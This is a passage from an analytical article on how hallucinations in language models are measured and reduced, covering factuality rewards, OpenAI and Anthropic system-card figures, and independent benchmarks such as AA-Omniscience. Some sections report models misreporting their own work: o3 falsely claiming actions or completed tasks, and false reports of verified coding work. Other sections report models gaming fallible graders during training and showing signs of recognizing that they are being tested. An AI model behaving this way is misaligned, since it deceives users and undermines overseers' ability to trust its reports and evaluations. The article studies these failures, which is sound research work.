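Luo and colleagues had more success when they retested two of the rewards, VeriScore and Binary RAR. Both raised F1 by more than 6 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but neither changed it by more than half a point on Qwen3-8B. If Binary RAR had removed false claims from Qwen's answers and kept the true ones, as it did in the original experiment, F1 should have risen. The benefit therefore seems to depend on details of the model or training that can't be identified from the published results.

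### What a checker's mistakes teach

Two researchers on the reproduction study labeled 300 claims by hand to test VeriScore. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many of the claims counted as errors in these experiments were therefore correct.

VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support for the claim. Training on those labels favors familiar facts that are easy to find online over obscure ones, so a model could improve its score without becoming more truthful. Scores also depend heavily on the evidence used. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against only the person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers.

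Binary RAR has the opposite weakness. It penalizes only contradictions, so it doesn't penalize obscure true claims, but it also misses invented details that no retrieved page discusses. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the share of claims without a contradiction, the model produced correct but less relevant statements. When they had the checker rate answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the checker scored highly.

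False alarms can also reward shorter answers, even when the model never makes a mistake. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of true claims. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer with five true claims would lose its reward about 5% of the time, and one with 20 true claims would lose it about 18% of the time.

Checkers can also fail to catch irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of the long answers from every method that wrote at length. Excluding these claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. The untrained model's precision fell too, so training did not create the problem, but a reward that counts such claims does not discourage them.

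Using the same kind of checker for training and testing can hide these problems. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models for the two, which guards against the quirks of one model, but both checkers followed the VeriScore procedure and no people checked the results. The scorer in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* sees no evidence during training, so it must judge claims from what it learned beforehand. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the pretrained model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes. They checked the scorer's training examples against Wikipedia to reduce that risk, but a false claim that the scorer misses would still earn a reward every time the model repeats it.

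## What AI companies report about successive models

The training experiments used open models, and the researchers published what they had changed. For commercial models, only the companies know how training differed between releases, and they choose which test results to publish. OpenAI has released hallucination results for models from o1 to GPT-6.1 Terra, but it has changed the questions and the scoring several times, so the results can't all be compared with one another.

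### The reversal of April 2025

OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that both models hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, its set of questions about people. The rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Some of the press took this as a sign of a growing problem. PC Gamer, relaying a New York Times report, published an article titled *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*.

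OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones. This fits its accuracy figures, since o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and o3 answered 59%. OpenAI did not give a formula for the hallucination rate. If the rate is a share of all questions, o1 declined to answer 37% and o3 only 8%. If it is a share of attempted questions, o1 declined 44% and o3 declined 12%. On either reading, o3 gave about 30 more answers per 100 questions, which added 12 correct answers and 17 to 20 wrong ones.

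The same thing happened on SimpleQA, to a lesser degree. o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, while o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, with no abstentions.

This explanation describes the change in behavior but not its cause, which OpenAI wrote would take more research to find. For o4-mini, which answered only 36% of the PersonQA questions correctly, OpenAI cited the model's small size, since smaller models have less world knowledge. A binary reward could have made o3 more likely to guess, as it did with the small models in the training experiments, but this is speculation because OpenAI did not disclose o3's rewards.

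### GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled. A language model with web access graded the responses and marked major and minor factual errors. GPT-5-thinking succeeds o3, and GPT-5-main succeeds GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The first three columns of figures below come from a chart in the GPT-5 system card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last column is calculated from them.

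| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Responses with a major error (%) | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.3 |

o3 made major errors about as often as GPT-4o did, so reasoning and search together had not made ChatGPT's answers more reliable by this measure. GPT-5-thinking then cut the share of responses with a major error by 78%. It gave up about half a correct claim per response and avoided about 0.8 incorrect ones, which most readers would probably accept.

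The tradeoff was worse for GPT-5-main, whose responses contained an average of 0.9 fewer correct claims and only 0.4 fewer incorrect ones than GPT-4o's. Its responses contained about 16% fewer claims overall, which explains only part of the reduction in major errors. With that many fewer claims but the same error rate per claim as GPT-4o, about 18% of its responses would have contained a major error, compared with the 11.6% that OpenAI measured.

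People who independently judged the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed, but the 4.5% figure could still be off by a fair amount. The comparison between models is more reliable. For example, if the grader wrongly flags the same share of every model's true claims, the real relative improvement over o3 is larger than the reported one.

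### GPT-5 with and without search

ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many developers who build on OpenAI's models do not use it. OpenAI therefore ran another set of tests with browsing on and with it off, using prompts from LongFact and FActScore that ask for long answers about concepts, about specific people, places and things, and about notable people's lives. The grader, o3, listed the relevant claims in each answer, checked them on the web in batches of ten, and marked each as true, false or unsure.

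The table gives the percentage of claims that were wrong. It combines two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Model | Concepts, search on → off | Specific subjects, search on → off | Biographies, search on → off |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.5 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 7.9 | 5.7 → 24.2 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 0.7 → 1.1 | 0.8 → 1.4 | 1.0 → 3.7 |
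| o4-mini | 3.1 → 2.3 | 4.1 → 9.6 | 5.1 → 37.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 0.6 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 3.7 |

Search mattered most for biographies, where turning it off roughly quadrupled the error rates of both o3 and GPT-5-thinking. Even without search, GPT-5-thinking's error rate was less than a fifth of o3's, so better searching cannot be the main reason for its lead on this test.

Better knowledge does not seem to be the reason either. On SimpleQA without web access, GPT-5-thinking got 55% of questions right and 40% wrong, while o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong. Accuracy rose by one point and abstention by about five points, gains that OpenAI calls slight.

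The two small models have similarly low SimpleQA accuracies, 22% and 24%, but without search o4-mini got 37.7% of its biographical claims wrong and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 3.7% wrong. GPT-5-thinking had the same 3.7% error rate, although it answers more than twice as many SimpleQA questions correctly as GPT-5-thinking-mini.

The most likely explanation is that the GPT-5 models learned to leave out low-confidence claims. They can do this in a long answer because they select which facts to include, but a SimpleQA question requires one particular fact, which the model must either give or decline to give. OpenAI did not chart how many claims the long answers contained, so it is hard to know how much detail the models omitted as a result.

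o3 was also an easy model to beat. Without search, GPT-4o got 0.9% of claims wrong on concepts, 1.1% on specific subjects and 5.6% on biographies. GPT-5-thinking did no better than that on the first two and somewhat better on the third. Much of the fivefold improvement over o3 therefore reversed a decline that had come with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. The test conversations from ChatGPT, where GPT-4o did almost as badly as o3, are better evidence that GPT-5-thinking improved on everything before it.

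### Rewards for admitting failure

OpenAI explained one part of GPT-5's training in some detail. Earlier reasoning models, o3 in particular, would sometimes claim to have taken actions they had not taken, or to have finished tasks they had not finished. To discourage this, OpenAI gave GPT-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. There were three main kinds:

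- coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or made to return errors
- requests with something essential missing, such as a question about an image that the user had not attached

The next table gives the results in percent. The first three rows show how often the model's response was deceptive, by which OpenAI means that it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The last row shows how often the model abstained on unanswerable AbstentionBench questions, so higher is better.

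| Test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87 | 9 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |
| AbstentionBench | 44 | 53 |

The improvement is large on the three tests that closely resemble the training tasks and modest on AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues built independently, using a much wider range of unanswerable questions. These results are the best evidence in OpenAI's documents that a specific post-training method reduced a specific kind of false statement. The link is still an inference, though a strong one, because OpenAI did not publish a version of the model trained without these rewards.

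GPT-5-thinking learned to recognize defective tasks, as did the model in Shi and colleagues' experiment with unanswerable math problems. Its 40% error rate on SimpleQA suggests that it learned much less about recognizing when it does not know a fact.

### Conversations that users flagged

In 2026, OpenAI began to emphasize a different test, based on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on these conversations, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization*. It also reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims in another internal test. heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses* specifies that the second figure was for critical requests in fields such as medicine, law and finance.

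A relative figure like this could describe a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, and those would matter very differently to a patient. heise online also notes that the new model answers more concisely. If OpenAI counted false claims instead of measuring the share of claims that were false, shorter answers would account for some of the decrease.

OpenAI again used flagged conversations to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model when it launched on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures: whether the response contains any factual error, and whether it repeats the error the user had reported. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher on these conversations than in ordinary use, because models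 had already failed in them.

That selection can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an older model and a newer one each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and both miss five of the same questions. On a test made up of only the 10 questions the older model missed, its error rate would be 100% and the newer model's would be 50%. OpenAI collected its conversations from users of "prior models" but did not specify which ones. The more of them that came from GPT-5.6 Sol or close relatives, the more the test favored Astra.

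The advantage was largest at very low reasoning settings, so Astra's improvement did not depend on longer reasoning. The model itself had changed, whether in the information it had stored or in how it selected which claims to make.

Later in September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and reported that they also made fewer factual errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Answer length is a more serious concern for these models. On HealthBench, a test of responses to health questions, GPT-6 Sol's answers were on average about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and GPT-6 Luna's were about 35% shorter than GPT-5.6 Luna's. OpenAI acknowledges that the shorter answers covered fewer of the details that the test scores.

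The first of the two measures counts any response with at least one error, so shorter responses tend to score better. If each claim has a 2% chance of error, cutting a response from 20 claims to 11 lowers its chance of containing an error from about 33% to 20%. OpenAI did not report the length of answers to the flagged conversations, so the size of this effect is uncertain. It probably explains little of Astra's improvement, since Astra's HealthBench answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

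GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26, 2026, as a faster and cheaper model for routine work. OpenAI advertises a "significant step up on factuality and coding" in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. Wheatley (2026) mentions in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents* that Terra did better on an internal test of prompts designed to trick models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again includes the test on flagged conversations.

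### False claims about the model's own abilities

The best-known hallucination figure for Astra comes from a different test, an "internal hallucination benchmark" in the results table of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 4.2% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. These scores are probably not the rates at which the models get facts wrong.

OpenAI lists the benchmark under "Alignment", among tests of whether the model circumvents restrictions or causes harm while using a computer. In the same post, OpenAI reports that Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it can do and what tools it has on a "capability-hallucination evaluation". OpenAI does not state that these are the same test, but the benchmark's placement and its similar ratio (12.2 to 4.2, or 2.9) make it likely.

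If so, the benchmark measures statements such as a model's claim that it has access to a file it cannot open. These count as hallucinations because they are false statements presented as fact, and they can do real damage when a model works unsupervised. But a model could stop making false claims about its tools without becoming more accurate about dates or medical facts.

Other tests in the system card measure similar behavior. In one, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable and checks whether the model says so in its final message. Another checks for false reports of completed or verified work in coding tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the search test 10 times as often as Astra and the coding test four times as often. On slightly updated versions of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the search test nearly 16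 times as often as GPT-6 Sol and the coding test nearly eight times as often.

These evaluations continue earlier tests that gave GPT-5 broken tools or left out images. They omit the standing instructions that OpenAI's products use to prevent the behavior being tested, so differences between models should reflect training more than prompting.

OpenAI also simulated its own employees' use of GPT-6 Sol for coding by running the model on about 50,000 of their past tasks. A review of the model's chains of thought flagged minor misbehavior in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Concealed uncertainty was among the categories that fell the most. This is encouraging because the tasks came from real work, although some of the improvement might come from models recognizing that they are being tested. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs of this in 4.8% of tasks and Astra's in 8.8%, compared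 with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which any of the three models had shown such signs, GPT-6 Sol's advantage on more serious misbehavior remained about the same.

### The changing Astra figures

The 4.2% figure changed twice within about a day of its publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes for Fortune from archived copies of the launch post:

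| Time (US Eastern) | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| By the evening of September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Several other results also changed, some in favor of Astra and some in favor of its competitors. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are not unusual, but that companies should report what changed when they revise a score.

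Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They noted that a company can rerun a test under different conditions until the result looks better, and complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

The number of items matters a great deal for a rate this low. With 200 items, chance alone would typically move a rate of 4.2% by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, so a second run could plausibly give 2%. With 2,000 items, chance would typically move it by less than half a point, and a change to 2% would almost certainly mean that the test conditions had changed. An outsider cannot tell whether a difference came from chance or from changed conditions.

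The ranking is the same in every published version. Astra led by 8.0 points in the first and last versions and by 7.4 in the middle one, but the ratio changed from about three times fewer hallucinations to almost five times fewer. OpenAI also notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Lower scores are better on this test, so it is unclear whether the figure comes from the model's best reasoning setting or its worst.

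### Anthropic's factual tests

Anthropic's reporting separates knowledge from abstention more clearly than most of OpenAI's recent figures do. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested its models on a set of difficult questions, 100Q-Hard, and recorded when a model said it was unsure. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 41% and 39.2% correctly.

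Mythos Preview's accuracy is a large 19 points higher than Opus 4.6's, probably because it has more factual knowledge. This does not necessarily mean that it gives fewer false answers. Opus 4.6 failed to answer 59% of the questions correctly, so if it expressed uncertainty on more than 32% of the questions, it gave fewer false answers than Mythos Preview. That would be the reverse of the change from o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini.

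Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. Anthropic extended its testing to 12 languages with ECLeKTic, a Google dataset drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. A model that learned a fact in one language may fail to recall it in another and invent an answer instead, so a low error rate in English does not guarantee a low one in other languages.

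### Disclosed and inferred causes

OpenAI discloses much less about how it reduced factual errors than about how it reduced some other faults. In the GPT-5 system card, it says it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward to make the models less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users). For factual errors, it says only that it focused on training the models to browse effectively and on reducing hallucinations when the models rely on internal knowledge. It does not describe a reward, the training questions or how it treated abstentions.

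A ternary reward would explain why GPT-5-thinking-mini abstains so often, and a reward for accurate claims would explain why the GPT-5 models write cautious biographies. Both methods work on small open models. But training on worked examples or preferences could produce similar behavior, and the system card doesn't show which of these methods OpenAI used.

In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that models can learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their internal reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. This supports the argument by Kalai and colleagues, made without evidence from inside a company, that incentives to guess explain why hallucination persists. OpenAI is describing a general risk rather than what happened to o3, but it did observe o3's training.

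OpenAI's disclosures about Astra are broader and less specific. The company attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. If that is right, post-training does not fully explain even Astra's greater honesty about its own work. OpenAI also penalized cheating and unauthorized actions whenever they arose in training, which could plausibly discourage false reports of success too.

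OpenAI also trained Astra on a large set of examples that apply its Model Spec to realistic situations. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave and, according to OpenAI, states that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. This training could have made Astra more careful about facts, but the size of any effect is unknown.

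OpenAI writes in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained both models with methods similar to Astra's and that this carried over Astra's advances in factuality. Similar gains in three models of different cost suggest that the improvement comes at least partly from the methods, not only from making a model larger. But "methods" may include the pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

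Some statements in these documents don't explain the differences between models. The Astra system card repeats the GPT-5 card's statement that reasoning models learn through training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The statement also applies to the o-series models that hallucinated more.

Comparing one model at successive stages of its training, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with Tülu 3, would be far more informative. Testing GPT-5 or Astra on SimpleQA before and after post-training would show directly how many of the avoided errors were due to that stage.

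## Independent tests across model generations

Outside testers can't examine a commercial model between training stages, but they can give successive models the same questions and count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The most useful record of this kind is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. The best model's net score at launch was slightly above zero. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder set of questions.

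OpenAI's newer models improved mostly by declining more questions, while Anthropic's latest model improved mostly by answering more questions correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gives almost no wrong answers but declines about half the questions. Tests of summaries and long conversations show less progress, and some newer reasoning models are less faithful to a document than older models.

### Changes to AA-Omniscience

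Artificial Analysis changed both the grader and the questions in 2026, so two models' published scores may differ only because the test changed.

On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgment. It applied the change to all its published results, so two published scores come from different graders only if one was copied before that date and the other after. Artificial Analysis reports that most models moved by less than a point on its overall index, but AA-Omniscience now makes up only 15% of that index, so a 5-point change on AA-Omniscience would move the index by only 0.75 points.

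In October, version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Hallucination rates from the two versions are still roughly comparable, but accuracy and net scores are not. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20, then dropping 20 questions it answered correctly leaves 40 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined out of 80. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its net score from 40 to 25, but its Omniscience hallucination rate stays at 50% because correct answers don't count toward that rate. GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern. At maximum effort, its hallucination rate was 51% on the old questions and 49.8% on the new ones.

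Chance affects these results less than those of smaller tests. Artificial Analysis asks each of the 3,000 questions once, so an accuracy near 50% would typically vary by about 0.9 percentage points between sets of similar questions.

### Knowing more and declining more

Every response to an AA-Omniscience question is correct, wrong, declined or partially correct, so if a new model makes fewer errors, it must give more responses of the other three kinds combined. The table shows how the drop in errors divides between correct answers and declined or partially correct responses for four pairs of models, in percent of all questions.

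| Older → newer model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra → GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.1 | 42.3 → 47.6 | 51.6 → 18.1 | 6.1 → 34.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 → Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 68.4 → 79 | 22 → 12 | 9 → 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 59 → 63 | 38 → 19 | 3 → 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 65.4 → 67.2 | 22.0 → 23.8 | 12.6 → 9.0 |

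The figures for Fable 5.2 come directly from Artificial Analysis. Those for the two Terra models, and for Fable 5.1 on version 1.1, come from a table on the website Suprmind that republishes Artificial Analysis's results. The row for Sol and Astra is partly reconstructed. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 92% and 51% and an accuracy gain of 4 points, and the remaining figures are calculated from these and Astra's net score of 44 on Jackson and colleagues' original questions.

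GPT-6.1 Terra made 33.5 fewer errors per 100 questions than GPT-5.6 Terra, with about 5 more correct answers and 28 more declined or partial ones. The newer model was also good at selecting which questions to decline. GPT-5.6 Terra was right on about 45% of the questions it attempted, so with the same knowledge and 28 more questions declined at random, GPT-6.1 Terra would have given about 13 fewer correct answers than its predecessor, but it gave about 5 more.

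The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The error share halved, from about 38% to 19%. Roughly 15 points of that 19-point drop came from Astra declining to answer more questions, since GPT-5.6 Sol had declined almost none.

Anthropic's models changed in the opposite way. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, errors fell by about 10 points and correct answers rose by about the same amount, while the share of declined and partial responses stayed at about 9%. Because Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, those declined and partial responses made up a larger share of the remaining questions, about 43% compared with 29% for Fable 5.1. If the hallucination rate had stayed at Fable 5.1's level of about 71%, the extra knowledge alone would have reduced errors from 22% to about 15%. By that calculation, knowledge explains roughly three-quarters of the reduction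 in errors, and a greater tendency to decline or answer partially explains the rest.

The 68.4% accuracy reported secondhand for Fable 5.1 is slightly suspect, because it is higher than the 67.2% that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for the older, easier questions. Most models, though not necessarily all, scored lower on the newer questions. If the 68.4% figure is too high, Fable 5.2's gain in knowledge was larger than the table suggests, and the conclusion would be the same.

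Fable 5.1 answered 1.8 more questions per 100 correctly than Fable 5, but also 1.8 more wrongly, so the net score did not change. Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Correct and wrong answers add up to only 91.0%, so about 2.4% were probably partially correct, and most of the last column in the table consists of refusals.

Safety filters also complicate comparisons between the Fable models. When a request triggers a filter, Anthropic's system can pass it to another model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. Fable 5.1 could fall back to either Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5. A fallback model that knows less lowers the score. For example, if Fable would get 70% of those questions right and the fallback model gets 50%, overall accuracy drops by 1.8 points, which equals the entire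 gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A small difference between Fable models may therefore come from the filter or the fallback.

### How recent the restraint is

Anthropic and OpenAI almost swapped positions between November 2025 and November 2026. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates, with Claude 4.5 Haiku below 30% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%. OpenAI's models did well mainly because they knew more, and GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 81%. By November 2026, Anthropic's best model led because it knew more, but its hallucination rate was about 57%, compared with 34.5% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

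Claude Opus 5 shows part of this shift in Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 but also answered more often when it was uncertain, with a hallucination rate of 50%. That figure predates the change of grader. Artificial Analysis likewise attributed Fable 5's lead in June to its accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate. A model that recalls more facts can get a higher net score even if it also guesses more often.

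Google's models improved first in knowledge and then in hallucination rate. Gemini 3 Pro answered considerably more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives both models a hallucination rate of 88%. Users still got fewer wrong answers, because at a constant rate of 88%, ten more correct answers per 100 questions mean about nine fewer wrong ones. The rate then fell to about 50% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which by April 2026 had the highest net score, 33, on Jackson and colleagues' test.

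Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released at the end of September, has a hallucination rate of 4%. It answers about 48% of the version 1.1 questions correctly and about 2% wrongly, and declines or partly answers the other half. When it gives a full answer, it is right about 96% of the time. Argon behaves differently from Gemini 3.1 Pro. This conclusion doesn't require a version 1.1 figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the change of questions barely affects the hallucination rate.

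### Which model suits which use

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score on version 1.1, about 46, although Fable 5.1 gives roughly ten times as many wrong answers. In the net score, one error cancels one correct answer, but few real uses weigh the two equally. The next table shows the score per 100 questions when a correct answer earns one point and an error loses 0, 1, 3 or 9.

| Cost of an error | GPT-6.1 Terra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
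|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 79 | 48 |
| 1 (the net score) | 30 | 67 | 46 |
| 3 | −7 | 43 | 42 |
| 9 | −115 | −29 | 30 |

Fable 5.2 is the better choice when an error does less than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That probably covers brainstorming, trivia, and first drafts that an expert will check. Argon is better when errors do more harm, such as when someone looks up a drug interaction or a program acts on the answer without anyone reading it. Some professional work has an even stricter standard. In a test of legal tasks designed with the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is.

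On these questions, GPT-6.1 Terra is no better than Argon at any penalty for wrong answers. It is a cheaper model for routine work, so the more relevant comparison is with GPT-5.6 Terra, which would score −9 with a penalty of 1 and −113 with a penalty of 3. GPT-6.1 Terra gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-5.6 Terra, so upgrading is worthwhile however heavily a user penalizes errors.

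A refusal is less of a problem if the answer can be found another way. With a search tool, Argon could look up the half of the questions it declines, while Fable 5.2 would first need to detect its own errors. But knowledge also makes searching more effective. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a programmer's question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that hasn't learned this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

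Telling Fable 5.2 the penalty for errors may not make it as cautious as Argon. In the *Nature* experiment, the models Kalai and colleagues tested became more careful when the question stated a penalty, but not careful enough. The AA-Omniscience prompt already tells models to answer only if they are confident, so Fable 5.2's error share was measured with one such warning in place.

Averages over 42 topics may also mislead a specialist. When the test began, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital choosing a model should look at scores on the health questions, because the overall leader may not be the best on them.

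### Other tests of recall

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both have results on all six tests below, so comparing them can help show whether the trend extends beyond AA-Omniscience. All figures are percentages.

| Test | What the figure measures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Accuracy | 55 | 72 |
| FACTS Parametric | Accuracy | 63 | 76 |
| FACTS Search | Accuracy | 64 | 84 |
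| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | Omniscience hallucination rate | 88 | 88 |
| FACTS Grounding | Responses that passed | 74 | 69 |
| Vectara's summaries | Summaries with a hallucination | 7 | 14 |

The first three rows show large gains in knowledge and in the use of search. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the error rate fell by 35% on Parametric and 55% on Search. These scores measure accuracy, so an "error" here is any response that is not correct, including an abstention. Google built both FACTS and SimpleQA Verified, so for Google's own models these results are less independent than those from the other two sources. However, AA-Omniscience also shows a gain in knowledge for Gemini 3 Pro.

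Among OpenAI's small models, GPT-5 Mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA Verified because it declined to answer much more often, but it also lost some accuracy. GPT-6.1 Terra and Astra later showed a similarly large increase in abstention without losing accuracy.

Accuracy alone gives the wrong impression of both companies' models, making Gemini 3 Pro look much more reliable than its tendency to guess justifies and GPT-5 Mini look like a step backward.

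### Summaries of documents

The last two rows of the table show the opposite result. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in about twice as many of Vectara's summaries as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and fewer of its responses passed FACTS Grounding, which also requires a model to stay within a supplied document. The drop on FACTS is only 5 points, and the judges on that test often disagree with people, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But the two tests use different documents and graders, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse on both.

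In Vectara's results from late 2025, other companies' newer reasoning models also did worse at summarizing than some older models. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model released in April 2025, hallucinated in fewer than 6% of its summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, which are newer and can reason before answering, each exceeded 10%. These results do not cover the models of late 2026, which may have improved.

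They also do not show that reasoning was the cause, since these models differ in many other ways. One plausible explanation is that a reasoning model looks for connections and implications and includes some in the summary, where even a sensible inference can go beyond the text. Greater knowledge could have the same effect. If an article gives only a politician's surname and the model adds the correct first name and party, the summary becomes more informative, but a grader who has only the article should mark the additions as unsupported. Greater knowledge could therefore explain both Gemini 3 Pro's gains on the recall tests and its losses on the document tests.

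Training a model to say "I don't know" does little to make its summaries more faithful, because the article it is summarizing already contains everything it needs. The model has to learn to leave out things it knows or can guess that the article doesn't say. A company could therefore halve its error share on AA-Omniscience without making its summaries any more faithful.

### Long conversations with and without search

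HalluHard requires models to support their claims with citations over several turns of conversation, which is harder than giving a short answer or a summary. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination was still common among the strongest models of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30% of its claims still failed.

Search lowered the hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from about 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 had the higher rate without search but the lower rate with it, so a ranking of models tested without search may not hold for people who use them with search.

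A model with a search tool can cite pages it has found, which largely eliminates invented references. Most of the remaining errors come from misreading a page or attributing to it something the model remembers from elsewhere. Fan and colleagues report that such errors persisted at high rates. Vectara measures a similar failure, in which the model has the right document but makes claims that the document doesn't support.

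Search can nearly solve SimpleQA, where a model needs to find one fact and copy it, but it still leaves many errors on HalluHard. A legal or medical answer in HalluHard contains many claims, some of which require the model to read a long document correctly.

Search can also increase errors in some cases, though it did not in HalluHard's overall results. In OpenAI's tests of long answers about concepts, o4-mini made slightly more errors with browsing than without it, perhaps because a model can pick up errors from the pages it reads. In conversations, a false statement in an early answer can also lead to later errors, because the model builds on its earlier text. Single-question tests such as AA-Omniscience cannot detect this.

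### The dispute over Gemini 4 Argon

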